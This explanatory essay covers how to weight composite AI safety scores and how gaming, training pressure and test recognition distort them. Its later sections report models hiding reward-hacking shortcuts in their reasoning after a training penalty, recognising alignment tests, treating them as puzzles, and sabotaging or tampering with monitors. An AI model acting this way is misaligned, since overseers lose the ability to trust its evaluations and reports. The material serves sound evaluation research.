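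In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of weighting the same observations. A language model judged responses against a list of criteria, and the researchers used the score to pick the better of two responses. In the starting version, another language model had rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The alternatives grouped the criteria into a hierarchy, applied a weighting scheme from an earlier method, or did both. With one judge, the starting version picked correctly 73.2% of the time and the alternatives 72.2% to 72.6%. With the other judge, the starting version picked correctly 73.0% of the time and the alternatives 71.3% to 73.3%.

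The result is consistent with the flat maximum, but the experiment didn't include equal weights or weights fitted to labels, so it doesn't show which of those is better. Qian and colleagues conclude that effort is better spent on the criteria than on the weights. That conclusion also needs more evidence, because their own improvements to the criteria raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points in a separate test on 750 pairs.

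### Testing a ranking with random weights

An evaluator with no criterion can't find out which weights predict best, but can find out whether the choice of weights affects the ranking. The usual procedure is a sensitivity test:

1. Put the signals on a common scale, orient them, and rank the agents with the chosen weights.
2. Draw a new set of positive weights at random and rescale them to add up to 1.
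3. Rank the agents again with the new weights.
4. Record whether the whole order is the same, whether the same agent is first, and the rank correlation with the original ranking.
5. Repeat this, say, 2,000 times and report how often each result occurred.

With 2,000 draws, a result that occurs 58% of the time has a standard error of about one percentage point, so more draws add little. How far the weights can move in the second step matters much more. For example, with equal weights on the three benchmarks, the four older models from Wang and colleagues' study rank in the order o3-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o, Claude-3-Haiku. The table shows how often that order stays the same, calculated exactly instead of by simulation.

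| How far each weight can move from one third, before rescaling | Whole order unchanged | o3-mini still first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either way | 100% | 100% |
| 20% either way | 98% | 100% |
| 50% either way | 77% | 100% |
| Any positive weights | 58% | 93% |

Someone who tried only the 20% range could truthfully report that the ranking was unchanged in 98% of trials. But AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, never gets more than 43% of the total weight in those trials, so they don't cover a buyer who thinks it deserves 60%. That buyer's weights reverse the order of the last three models.

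For almost any index, arithmetic also nearly guarantees that the old and new scores will agree closely when the weights change only slightly, so we learn little about a particular index by finding that they do. If each weight moves independently by up to 20%, the weights have a coefficient of variation of about 0.12. The earlier formula then gives a correlation of about 0.99 between the old and new scores, even when the signals are unrelated to one another.

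The method of drawing weights affects the result even when there is no stated limit. The last row of the table treats all combinations of positive weights as equally likely. A common shortcut is to draw three numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total. This produces too many sets of nearly equal weights and would raise the 58% to 63%.

With more signals, independent draws also rarely produce the disagreements that people have. Suppose an index has four signals about refusing harmful requests and four about planted instructions. Even if all combinations of weights are equally likely, the four refusal signals get more than three-quarters of the total weight in only 7% of draws, because high and low weights within the family tend to cancel. But someone who worries mainly about harmful requests would raise all four together. Drawing each family's weight first,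 and then dividing it among the family's signals, tests this kind of disagreement properly.

The test doesn't use a criterion, so a perfectly stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. If one agent beats another on every signal, it stays ahead in every trial, even if all the signals come from a judge that rates answers as safe because they are long. The test also takes the list of signals and their signs as given, so it can't reveal that an index left out careless deletion of files or that a signal has the wrong sign.

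Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured one such shared error. They gave language-model judges records of agents' actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a section at the start. Three people checked that each rewrite was equivalent. Depending on the judge and the kind of rewrite, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the changes that occur when the same judge rereads the same prompt. If every signal in an index comes from that judge, the agents' scores partly reflect the policy's wording, and trying thousands of different weights would not remove that error.

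Weng and colleagues combine their own results into a composite score for judges, with hand-set weights. It starts from 1 and subtracts a multiple of the following sum:

- 0.4 times the extra rate of changed verdicts under equivalent rewrites
- 0.3 times the share of changes in the wrong direction when the policy becomes more lenient
- 0.3 times the share of all changed verdicts that were unreasonable, meaning that the case was clear and the rewrite equivalent

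The judges' scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.70. The unreasonable share was the most influential component, although the extra rate of changes has the largest weight. The unreasonable share ran from 18% to 43% among the four main judges, which separates them by up to 0.075. The extra rate of changes was at most 0.091, so it can separate two judges by no more than about 0.036 before the multiplication. Almost no changes were in the wrong direction.

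That third component also has a flaw that changing the weights cannot fix. It measures the share of verdict changes that are unreasonable, so a judge that makes one unreasonable change out of three gets the same mark as a judge that makes 100 out of 300.

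## Which weights hold up when an agent can game some of the signals?

The comparisons so far assume that nobody changes an agent just to raise its score. But a good safety score can win contracts, so developers have a reason to game the signals behind it by changing them without changing the behaviour they are meant to indicate. For example, a developer could train an agent to refuse the exact prompts in a public jailbreak test. Some signals are much easier to game than others, and the weights determine how much gaming the easy ones raises the score.

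### The most that gaming can gain

Suppose the scoring rule is public and fixed, including the averages and standard deviations used for standardising. Raising signal i by one unit costs cᵢ, and a developer has a budget of B. Each unit of money spent on signal i raises the score by wᵢ/cᵢ, where wᵢ is the signal's weight. The developer does best by spending everything on the signal with the largest ratio, so the most the score can rise is

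B × (largest wᵢ/cᵢ)

Let cᵢ measure how hard signal i is to game. An evaluator whose weights add up to 1 wants to make the largest ratio of weight to cᵢ as small as possible. If that largest ratio is m, no weight can be more than m × cᵢ, so the weights can add up to 1 only if m is at least 1 divided by the sum of the cᵢ. m reaches this minimum when every signal has the same ratio, which means that the weights are proportional to the cᵢ. Equal weights are therefore best only when all the signals are equally hard to game.

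With costs of 1, 1 and 4 and a budget of 1, a developer can gain 0.33 under equal weights by raising either of the signals that cost 1. Cost-proportional weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 reduce the gain to 0.17. The table adds two other ways the signals might move.

| How the signals can move | Gain, equal weights | Gain, cost-proportional weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each further unit costs the same | 0.33 | 0.17 |
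| Cost rises with the square of the change | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Every signal rises by 1 at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, each further increase in a signal costs more than the last, so the developer raises all three signals a little. The largest gain is then √(B · Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ). Cost-proportional weights are still the best choice, but they help less.

No weighting helps in the third row, because adding 1 to every signal adds 1 to any weighted average. All the signals could rise together like this if one language model grades them all and gives long answers higher scores, and a developer trains an agent to write long answers.

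Gaming changes a ranking only if some agents gain more from it than others. The invented agents A and B scored 0.07 and 0.62 under equal weights. Suppose truthfulness is the signal with a cost of 4, and only A's developer games, with a budget of 2. Under equal weights, A gains 0.67 and overtakes B. Under cost-proportional weights, A starts at 0.15 and gains 0.33, so it stays below B's 0.75. If all the developers spend the same amount at the same costs, the order doesn't change under either set of weights. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) likewise point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that if people are all equally good at gaming, predictions are as accurate as before, although everyone has wasted effort.

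The derivation also leaves out validity. Suppose the three signals are uncorrelated, and the two that are easy to game each have a validity of 0.5, while the one that is hard to game has a validity of 0.1. Replacing equal weights with weights proportional to how hard each signal is to game would halve the possible gain from gaming, but it would also lower the score's validity from 0.64 to 0.33. An evaluator who expects little gaming would do better with equal weights.

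### Attacks on malware detectors

Computer security provides a direct test, because malware writers change their software to get past detectors. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a detector that scores Android apps with a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. They compared the standard detector with a version that capped the size of every weight, which made the weights much more even.

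The simulated attacker knew the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. Both detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps. The share of malware the standard detector caught fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while the capped detector's fell that far only after 15 changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in the capped one, so a single change could do much less damage to the capped detector. Without an attack, the capped detector caught slightly less malware than the standard one.

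Demontis and colleagues also proved that if every feature is equally easy to change, the attacker gains least per change when all the weights are the same size, which is the equal-cost case of the result above. Their detector still learned the sign and size of each weight from 30,000 apps, and the cap only stopped any weight from becoming too large, so it doesn't show that evaluators should give up fitting weights.

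Another version used only features that an attacker couldn't remove from an app. It caught much less malware even without an attack, so dropping every signal that someone might game can make detection much worse. No weights helped against an attacker who could change many features, because the malicious apps then looked almost the same as harmless ones.

The best weights can depend on how the attacker spreads the changes. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sparse attacks, which change a few features a lot, from dense attacks, which change many features slightly. The researchers trained spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files with different shrinkage penalties. Penalizing the single largest weight, which produces even weights, gave the most security against sparse attacks in both cases.

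Against dense attacks, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights did better. The evidence for this is much thinner, since it comes from one example in which an attacker altered an image of a handwritten 9 until the detector classified it as an 8. If all the signals in an index are equally hard to game and the weights only have to add up to 1, equal weights are best against both kinds of attack. The two penalties gave the detectors different weights because the detectors also had to fit data.

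### A field experiment with weights that anticipate gaming

In the malware studies, researchers simulated the gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid real people to do it. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, as some lenders there do when deciding whom to lend to. The experiment had three stages:

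1. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones. This showed their natural behaviour and how well it predicted characteristics such as income.
2. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily they could change it.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced standard weights and others faced weights designed to anticipate gaming. Some saw the formula and others didn't.

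The researchers assumed that the effort needed to change a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person then changes each behaviour by its weight divided by a measure of how hard it is to change. The robust method chooses the weights that should predict best after everyone has responded this way. It therefore accounts for both validity and the difficulty of gaming, which the simple derivation doesn't.

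On the researchers' scale of how hard a behaviour is to change, sending texts scored 0.03, making calls scored 0.48 and changing the average length of a call scored more than 3 million. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The table shows the weights for predicting income, in US cents per action.

| Behaviour | Standard weight | Robust weight |
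|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust method cut the weight on sending texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on making calls by only 13%. The next table gives the typical payment error across all the characteristics, in dollars.

| Condition | Standard weights | Robust weights |
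|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Measured, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, formula public | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Publishing the formula raised the error of the standard weights by 23%. The error of the robust weights with a public formula was only 9.3% higher than that of the standard weights with a secret formula. For income alone, the robust weights also had a lower error than the standard weights when the formula was public (3.48 against 3.68), but the difference was within the margin of error.

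Gaming did much less damage than the researchers' model predicted. The model predicted an error of 7.78 for the standard weights when the formula was public, but the measured error was 4.64. The robust weights were still better, but an evaluator who relied on the model would have greatly overestimated their benefit.

Few evaluators could run an experiment like this to measure costs. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated them from answers to hypothetical questions instead. The answers suggested that calling was only about 1.4 times as costly to change as texting, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, their model predicted that weights based on the survey would achieve about 80% of the possible improvement for income. For intelligence, the survey-based weights gave no improvement, though there was little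 to gain.

These results apply to AI agents only by analogy. None of these studies measured how hard it is for a developer to raise a safety signal, and a large AI company could spend far more on gaming than a participant trying to earn ten dollars. Sending more texts also doesn't change a phone user's income, but training an agent to ignore planted instructions may make it safer as well as raise its score. The relevant measure is how hard it is to raise the signal without improving the behaviour. If an evaluator gives a signal little weight because it is easy to improve honestly, developers have less reason to improve it.

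### Why refitting the weights is not enough

If an evaluator instead refits the weights after developers have gamed the score, the weights may never settle. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a regression put most of the weight on an easily gamed signal, and its average squared error rose from 0.25 to 4,198 once people responded. Refitting moved the weight to other signals, people gamed those, and the next refit moved it back. After 1,000 rounds the error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, while weights that anticipated the gaming had an error of 6.9. The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly refitting can go, and in other cases the weights do settle.

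Even when refitting settles on a set of weights, those weights may not be the best available. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision that depends on one signal. Each agent raises its signal by an amount proportional to the signal's weight and to the agent's ability to game it. A larger weight therefore causes more gaming, and because agents differ in this ability, the signal becomes less informative.

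They illustrate this with a case in which refitting settles at a weight of about 0.7, but a weight of 0.6 would give better decisions. The table shows a case that matches their figures. The agents' natural behaviour has a variance of 1, and their gaming ability has a variance of 0.93 and is unrelated to their natural behaviour.

| Weight in use | Weight a new regression would suggest | Average squared error |
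|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

At 0.69, the weight is the best one for the data that agents produce in response to it, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Lowering it slightly barely changes how well it fits those data, for the same reason that validity has a flat maximum. But the lower weight reduces gaming, which makes the signal more informative.

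The evaluator then has to keep the weight at 0.60 even though a regression on the new data will give 0.75, because adopting 0.75 would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik therefore argue for committing in advance to giving the signal less weight than the data seem to justify. They point out that this is hard in a competitive market, since a bank that ignored some of the information in credit scores would lose out to banks that used all of it. The same could be true of companies choosing AI agents.

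With only one signal, changing its weight can't directly change a ranking. The stakes attached to the score, such as the size of a contract, matter instead. In a 2020 paper, the economist Ian Ball extended the model to several signals, with agents that differ in natural behaviour and gaming ability on each one. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, Ball mainly asks how an intermediary should combine the signals into one score when someone else makes the decision. An organisation that publishes a safety index for buyers is in a similar position. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule for a decision-maker who can commit in advance responds less to every signal than the rule that refitting would settle on.

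### Audits

Giving a signal less weight also wastes what it reveals about honest agents. An evaluator who can check for gaming may be able to keep the weight higher. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such checks to a model in which an applicant must reach a threshold score. If the applicant is short by g, the price of faking signal i is

g × cᵢ/wᵢ + pᵢ × Δ

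where pᵢ is the chance of detection and Δ is how much worse off the applicant is when caught than when accepted. The first part is the cost of gaming from the earlier derivation, and the second is the expected loss from an audit. The applicant uses the cheapest way to reach the threshold, as long as it costs less than acceptance is worth.

In their example, a loan applicant's score is 1 point short of acceptance, and every weight is 1. Faking income costs 0.3, faking a report of assets costs 0.2, and earning a genuine credential costs 0.6. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If audits detect 5% of fakes, the expected cost, including the penalty, is 0.4 for faking income and 0.3 for faking assets, so the applicant fakes the assets. If audits detect 40%, these expected costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential, although the weights and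 the initial costs are unchanged. Detection rates of 15% for income and 20% for assets would have been just enough to remove the advantage of faking.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that in their model the best level of auditing only just deters gaming. More auditing does harm because audits sometimes accuse honest applicants. Applicants respond only to pᵢ × Δ, the probability of an audit times the penalty, so rare audits with severe penalties can deter them as well as frequent audits with mild ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare will prefer more frequent audits.

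For an AI agent, an audit could mean repeating a public test with new prompts and penalising the developer if the result is much worse. Small tests would make false accusations a serious problem. If an honest agent refuses 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and both tests have 100 prompts, the second result will be at least five points lower than the first by chance about one time in seven. The model also assumes that a fake is a distinct act that an audit can detect. With an AI agent, it may be hard to tell whether the developer trained on the test or the new prompts were harder.

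### Secret weights

In the Kenyan experiment, keeping the formula secret worked in the short run. When participants could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they couldn't. But the researchers prevented participants from learning by never giving anyone a secret challenge after a public one for the same characteristic. Lenders don't have that protection, and Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula over several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

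Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its results. A weighted sum is especially easy to infer. If an index publishes six signals and a total for each agent, the results of six agents are normally enough to solve for all six weights. Publishing only the totals would make this harder, but buyers could then no longer see why an agent scored badly.

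Hiding the weights may achieve little even if nobody discovers them, because a developer can still know which signals are easy to game. In the example with costs of 1, 1 and 4, suppose a developer doesn't know which signals count most and so expects each to have a weight of 1/3. Spending the whole budget on one of the signals that cost 1 then raises the score by 0.33 on average, the same as if the weights were equal and public.

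Hiding the test prompts is more useful because it makes the signals themselves harder to game. If secret prompts raised the effort needed to game the two easier signals from 1 to 4, the most a developer could gain under equal weights would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. All three signals would then be equally hard to game, so equal weights would be the best choice, and the evaluator could publish them.

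## What happens when models are trained on the score or recognise the test?

A developer can also make a safety score less valid without trying to game it, by using it to choose which version of an agent to release or by rewarding the agent for high scores during training. An evaluator's earlier measurement of the score's validity may not hold for the resulting agents.

Suppose a signal has a validity of 0.70, and both the signal and actual safety are normally distributed. Each developer makes ten versions of its agent and releases the one that does best on the signal. The released agents average 1.54 standard deviations above the old mean on the signal but only 1.08 above it in actual safety, because the winning version usually owes part of its lead to errors in its favour. The released agents are safer, but they also have similar signal values, so the signal is much worse at ranking them.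 Its validity among them falls to 0.50, or to 0.39 if each developer makes 100 versions.

If the relation between the signals and the criterion is linear, a regression fitted beforehand is still correct after agents are selected by their signals, because selection doesn't change how much safer an agent tends to be for each extra unit of a signal. The regression becomes inaccurate when training produces agents that reach high scores in ways that were rare among the agents the evaluator studied. Hand-set weights have the same weakness, because the people who chose them were also thinking of the earlier agents.

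### How training changes what a signal means

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The table shows an invented agent before and after training that rewards it for passing a safety test.

| Kind of run | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the test | 60% | 91.4% |
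| Unsafe, passes the test | 5% | 7.6% |
| Safe, fails the test | 5% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe, fails the test | 30% | 0.9% |

Training reduced unsafe runs from 35% of the total to 8.5%, but the share of unsafe runs that the test caught fell from 86% to 10%. Unsafe runs that pass the test became more common because the reward did not distinguish them from safe ones.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for such changes. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of an output, and let s be how much of some trait the output shows. The average level of the trait then changes by

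Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In the table, training multiplies the probability of every passing run by 1.52. For the trait "unsafe but passes", the covariance is 0.05 × 1.52 − 0.05 = 0.026, which is the rise from 5% to 7.6%. A trait that isn't part of the reward can therefore become more or less common if it tends to occur in outputs that receive high or low rewards.

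Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The unrewarded trait rose when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but only correct answers earned a reward. The trait was the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and the formula closely tracked how it changed over 100 training steps. If the suggestions are right 90% of the time in training, answers that follow them usually earn the reward, so training can strengthen the model's tendency to agree as well as its arithmetic.

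Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. Either approach could help predict which signals in a safety index will change when a developer trains a model on something else.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The written reasoning therefore became a less reliable signal of the model's behaviour.

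Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

An evaluator who counted shortcut-related words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour probably got worse. An expert or a regression fitted to models from before the accident might reasonably have given that count a large weight.

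The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise, since shortcuts may have become more common for other reasons.

### Composite scores as training rewards

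Two studies from 2026 used composite scores as training rewards and compared different weights. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to use tools safely. Their reward combines four parts: which tools the agent uses, what information it passes to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps. Each part is a list of yes-or-no checks, and ordinary code can carry out nearly all of them.

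The weights depend on whether the request is harmful. For harmful requests, tool use has a weight of 3, the final response 2.5, information passed to tools 0.5, and helpfulness 0. For harmless requests, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and the other parts 0.5 each. Loye and colleagues compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each task. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and scores for ordinary tool use between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher, so tailoring the weights to each task brought no clear benefit.

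Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, found a larger effect. They had a language model compare every pair of criteria for judging a response and choose the more important one or rate them equal. They turned each preference into a fixed ratio and calculated the weights that best fit all the ratios. For example, if correctness matters more than a heading or a friendly closing, and those two matter equally, a ratio of 3 gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A correct answer with neither extra then scores 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a wrong answer with both. Under equal weights, the wrong answer would score higher.

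On six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 5.79%, from 72.0% to 76.2%. The table gives the average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0 |
| Language model assigns all weights at once | 73.2 |
| Less weight for overlapping criteria (best rival method) | 74.7 |
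| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 75.7 |

Asking the model to assign all the weights at once hardly helped, so weights based on judged importance aren't automatically better than equal weights. The result for pairwise comparisons may also be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and one other setting separately for each benchmark. However, every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the best rival on average across four of the benchmarks.

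They then used the scores as rewards to train three models. The next table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares responses.

| Model | Before training (%) | Equal weights (%) | Importance weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |

For the smallest model, the win rate rose by 40.87% in relative terms with importance weights and 14.12% with equal ones. This gap is much larger than the 5.79% in ranking, partly because the relative figures are divided by a low starting win rate. Importance weights beat equal weights by 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points in win rate after training, and by 1.3 to 4.2 points in ranking accuracy. Win rate and accuracy aren't directly comparable, so it isn't clear that training amplified the effect of the weights.

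An evaluator who ranks responses by a composite score applies the weights once, to responses that already exist. Training applies them at every step, while the model is still learning what to produce. A model rewarded equally for headings and correctness can therefore learn to add headings first if that is easier than being correct.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compared. Loye and colleagues compared two sets of unequal weights for four broad parts that all matter, while Yang and colleagues compared unequal weights with equal ones on lists that mix essential criteria with trivial and overlapping ones. Equal weights are a much worse choice for such lists, and Loye and colleagues did not test them. Neither study fitted weights to outcomes, so neither shows whether weights learned from incidents would make better rewards than hand-set ones.

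### Behaviours left out of the score

No choice of weights protects a behaviour that the reward leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a person who cares about several things and an AI system whose goal covers only some of them. Because all of these things draw on limited resources, the system can keep doing better on its goal by taking resources from whatever the goal omits. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete goal for long enough makes the result arbitrarily bad for the person.

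A small example shows why the early results can look good. Suppose an agent divides 3 units of effort among three behaviours, the third of which is care in deleting files. Its real value is the product of the three amounts, but its score is the average of only the first two.

| Stage of training | Each scored behaviour | Care with files | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 1 unit of effort unused | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
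| Unused effort goes to scored behaviours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Some effort moves from care with files | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| More effort moves | 1.45 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| All effort goes to scored behaviours | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

At first, the score and the real value rise together, so an evaluator who measured validity at this point would find a strong positive relationship between them. Later, the score keeps rising while the real value falls to zero. Different positive weights would change how the agent divides its effort between the two scored behaviours, but the agent would still end up putting no effort into care with files.

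The argument depends on competition for resources, but an omitted behaviour that usually accompanies the rewarded ones can improve, as the covariance formula implies. Loye and colleagues tested which happens by training the same model again with one part of the reward removed each time. Removing response safety lowered the average safety score by 12.0 points and removing tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7, with almost no effect on ordinary tool use. Removing the checks on information passed to tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered tool use by 3.8. An evaluator who looked only at the safety score would have concluded that these checks were harmful.

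*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The scorer therefore rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

Leaving things out of the final evaluation can be just as misleading. Loye and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, and used their own reward to decide which response was better. This training broke two of the three models.

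| Model | Average failure rate on four safety tests (%) | Success at ordinary tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, DPO | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, original | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DPO | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The broken models produced repetitive text or failed to call tools at all, which limits the harm an agent can do. Both had lower failure rates than the original models on all four safety tests, so any positive weights on those tests would rank them as safer than the originals. A plain average also ranks them as safer than the RUBAS versions. For Qwen3-14B, enough weight on Agent-SafetyBench, a test of ten kinds of agent failure, would reverse that order, because the broken version failed 45.6% of the time on it and the RUBAS version 21.0%.

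### Rewards that stop being useful

Even when a reward covers the right behaviours, training can push one of them too far. Past some point, quality falls as the reward rises. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues found that for composite rewards, this point depends on how the components are correlated. Limits found for each component separately may therefore be wrong when the components are combined.

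One remedy is to let the weights change during training. The developer sets a target for each component, and the training procedure lowers that component's weight once the model reaches the target. The developer then has to decide how much of each component is enough, rather than how much each one matters. Finding the targets still requires some better measure of quality, at least for a while.

Later methods limit components more simply. Fan and colleagues cap each judge score, so a model can't keep earning more reward on one criterion. The yes-or-no checks in *RUBAS* have the same effect, since an agent gains nothing more from a check after passing it. These limits don't prevent every shortcut. Loye and colleagues had to penalise empty reasoning, because a model could otherwise learn to meet the safety checks by dropping its reasoning altogether.

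### Models that recognise a test

A score can mislead even if the agent was never trained on it, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of deception, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026. According to Forkast, the model expressed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

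These percentages count how often each model said it recognised a test. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often, just as the model in Google's accident mentioned its shortcuts less often. The percentages also don't show how much recognition changed either model's behaviour.

Suppose, though, that two agents recognise 16% and 43% of their tests and never misbehave when they do. If an agent recognises a share q of tests and its true failure rate is f, its measured failure rate is

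(1 − q) × f

With true failure rates of 10% and 14%, the two agents have measured rates of 8.4% and 8.0%, so the more dangerous one looks safer. This reversal happens on any signal where the second agent's true failure rate is higher than the first's but less than 1.47 times as high. If it happens on every signal, no positive weights can put the two agents in the right order. An evaluator who knew both values of q could correct the rates by dividing by 1 − q, but counting how often an agent's reasoning mentions being tested will miss any test it recognises without saying so.

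A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google DeepMind, notes the post's finding that the models sometimes acted less safely because they were aware of being tested. In one case, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and should pass. In such cases, Gemini often treats the environment in its reasoning as a hacking puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The comment also mentions that sabotage became less common when an automated investigator removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the prompts.

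If recognising the test improves some signals and worsens others, the weights affect the size of the error. But an evaluator would have to know the direction and size of each effect to choose weights that cancel the error, and these effects could change with the next model.

### Held-out signals, fresh tests and consistency checks

The most direct protection is to keep some signals out of training. In the earlier example, training reduced the share of unsafe runs that the test caught from 86% to 10%. A second test that also caught 86% at the start would still catch 86% afterwards if its errors were unrelated to the first test's, but only 10% if they were exactly the same. Two tests graded by the same language model may make many of the same errors, so a held-out signal should use a different kind of measurement as well as different prompts.

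An agent's written reasoning is a good candidate to keep out of the training score. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a language model that read an agent's reasoning was much better at detecting shortcuts in coding tasks than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning could undermine that advantage, and Google cites its own accident as a reason not to do so.

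Developers could also look for shortcuts inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies shortcuts and that small detectors, called probes, can pick it up. Probes could still work when a model stops mentioning its shortcuts. But training can also change how a model represents a concept. The full Price equation includes this change in its second term, the average of ω times the change in each output's trait score, which is zero only if the measurement keeps the same meaning. Developers would therefore need to recheck a probe after further training, even if they never trained against it.

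A developer can also optimise for a held-out signal by accident. If they test ten versions of an agent on it and release the one that scores best, they have selected on the signal, and its validity among released agents will fall even though no version was trained on it. Developers can avoid this by using one set of tests to choose between versions and another for the final report.

If the problem is that models recognise tests, fresh tests also have to look real. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* used coding tasks from Google DeepMind's own alignment research code that closely matched how its staff use AI. The researchers inserted no weaknesses, because the tasks already gave a misaligned model opportunities, such as tampering with the system that monitors its reasoning. An agent has fewer clues that such a task is a test. However, realistic tasks take more work to build, and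 an evaluator can't easily publish them without making them recognisable to later models.

Evaluators can check whether an agent recognises a test by running the same task with and without wording that suggests one. If the failure rates differ, the score partly reflects the wording. Equal rates are less conclusive, since the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

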